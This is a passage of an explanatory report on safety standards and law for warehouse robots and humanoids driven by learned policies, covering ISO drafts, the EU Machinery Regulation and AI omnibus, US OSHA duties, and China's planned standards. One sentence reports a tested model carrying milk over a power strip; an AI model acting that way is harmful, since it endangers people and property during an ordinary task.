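None of these standards fully covers a two-legged robot in a warehouse. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for ISO 25785-1, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility, ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance. The new standard is meant to fill this gap, and was a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically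 stable industrial mobile robots*.

| Robot | Main standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to a warehouse floor | ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |
| Arm on a stable wheeled base in the same warehouse | ISO 10218 for the arm, ISO 26058-1 for the base | ISO 26058-1 is a working draft |
| Two-legged robot in the same warehouse | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Robot in a shop or home | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a new one awaiting approval in June 2026 |

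The draft for balancing robots applies only where the public has no free access, and it excludes robots whose movement a person controls entirely by remote. It covers the robot itself, and a later Part 2 will cover finished installations, such as a robot fitted into a warehouse's aisles.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, expects the standard ISO 25785-1 in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. She says the industry can't easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the group decided to cover robots that may fall when they lose power. She adds that standards aren't laws, but companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification.

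### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer may check its own compliance. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories that need an outside assessment. Two of them cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the manufacturer sells the component separately or builds it into a machine.

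The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but most developers stop training before they install a model. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that such a frozen model counts too, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. A narrower reading would exclude frozen models because their behaviour no longer changes. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a frozen model can miss a person in a hood as easily as one that is still learning. But it is one consultancy's interpretation, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask its assessor early.

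The warehouse's learned policy performs no safety function, so this rule wouldn't require an outside assessment of it, but other parts of the Regulation still affect it. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. This would rule out letting the policy's computer change the scanner's zone without restriction. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and can operate with some autonomy, its control system must also keep it within its defined task and movement space.

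The Regulation also requires records that accident investigators have often lacked. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. It must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions available for one year. Only national authorities can request these logs, and only to check compliance, so the logs won't automatically lead to public accident statistics.

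The Regulation requires that machinery be stable enough not to overturn and that a power failure not create a dangerous situation. These requirements are particularly hard to meet for a robot that has to balance. If an objective is beyond the state of the art, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. Makers of humanoids will probably have to rely on that clause, at least until ISO 25785-1 makes clearer what is achievable.

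The law and the statistics treat software updates differently. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it raises the risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start wouldn't meet this definition, even though it resets the count of failure-free hours. But the original risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution, so an assessor could ask how the manufacturer will test each new version.

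### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of duties on AI safety components in machinery. An amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed most of this overlap. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standards, describes the machinery change in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

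The duties for high-risk AI in machinery will now move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission takes until then, the new Regulation will apply to machinery for about a year and a half without them.

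The omnibus also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. The term now covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and one whose failure endangers them. A function that serves only automation or convenience isn't a safety function. The warehouse's policy stacks boxes, but its failure could hurt someone, so lawyers could argue over whether it is a safety component. Even if it is, the AI Act treats it as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, so the policy probably isn't high-risk.

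European law thus puts more duties on learned models that decide when to stop a machine than on those that decide how to move it. That makes sense for a robot arm with a certified scanner, but less for a humanoid that needs its learned balance software to carry out the stop.

In May 2026, before the omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and the state of science and technology until harmonised standards appear.

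### The United States and China

US workplace law puts the main duty on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has detailed rules on machine guards and lockout but none specifically for robots. Employers do not need approval from a federal agency before they put an industrial robot into use.

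After a robot accident in a warehouse, OSHA would normally investigate the warehouse operator rather than the company that trained the robot's control policy. To cite an employer under the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards can help prove this. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the US version of ISO 10218, covers many familiar hazards of robot arms, but OSHA would find it harder to show that an employer should have recognised an unusual error in a learned model. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees, so it would do little to protect a customer in a shop.

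China has moved faster on humanoids, although most of its rules don't exist yet. A committee of its industry ministry released a standards system for these robots on 28 February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists its six parts, one of which is safety and ethics. The system is a framework for organising standards, so a manufacturer can't test a robot against it.

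In December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards and allowed 18 months to develop each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), a Russian news report. The public had a week to comment. One of these standards, on ethics, would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

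If all these schedules hold, the Chinese standards, ISO 25785-1 and the EU's new AI requirements will arrive within a few months of each other in mid-2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, and Global Times reports that Chinese factories made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. For at least a year, then, companies and their assessors will have to decide without finished rules what evidence is enough.

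### Limit the robot or test its behaviour?

Engineers disagree about where most of that evidence should come from. Some want to extend existing functional safety methods, with separate limits around the learned model and strict requirements for any model inside a safety function. ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in draft in mid-2026, follows this approach. The argument for it is very strong when the danger comes from a moving arm. No developer can test every new version of the policy for 3 million hours, but engineers can calculate the failure rate of a two-channel safety controller before the first robot ships, and updates to the policy don't change that rate.

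Others, including Koopman, want direct evidence of how the whole system behaves. A robot can meet every required performance level and still do harm, as when GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The argument is stronger for a walking robot, which can't stop safely without its balance software.

The warehouse needs both kinds of evidence, for different claims. The claim that the arm won't hit anyone should rest on the scanner and safety controller, because behavioural tests could rarely show a low enough failure rate. Claims about what the arm picks up, how firmly it holds an object and where it puts the object down have to rest on tests of the policy.

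Neither approach works well for a severe hazard that no simple sensor can detect and that developers can't test for long enough. A warehouse, for example, can block the policy from handling drums of solvent with a robot arm and use a forklift instead, which is better than accepting a claim of one failure in 80,000 hours. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed can't avoid its most dangerous task. Its developers would have to compare its failure rate with that of human carers, and decide with regulators how much uncertainty in that rate is acceptable.
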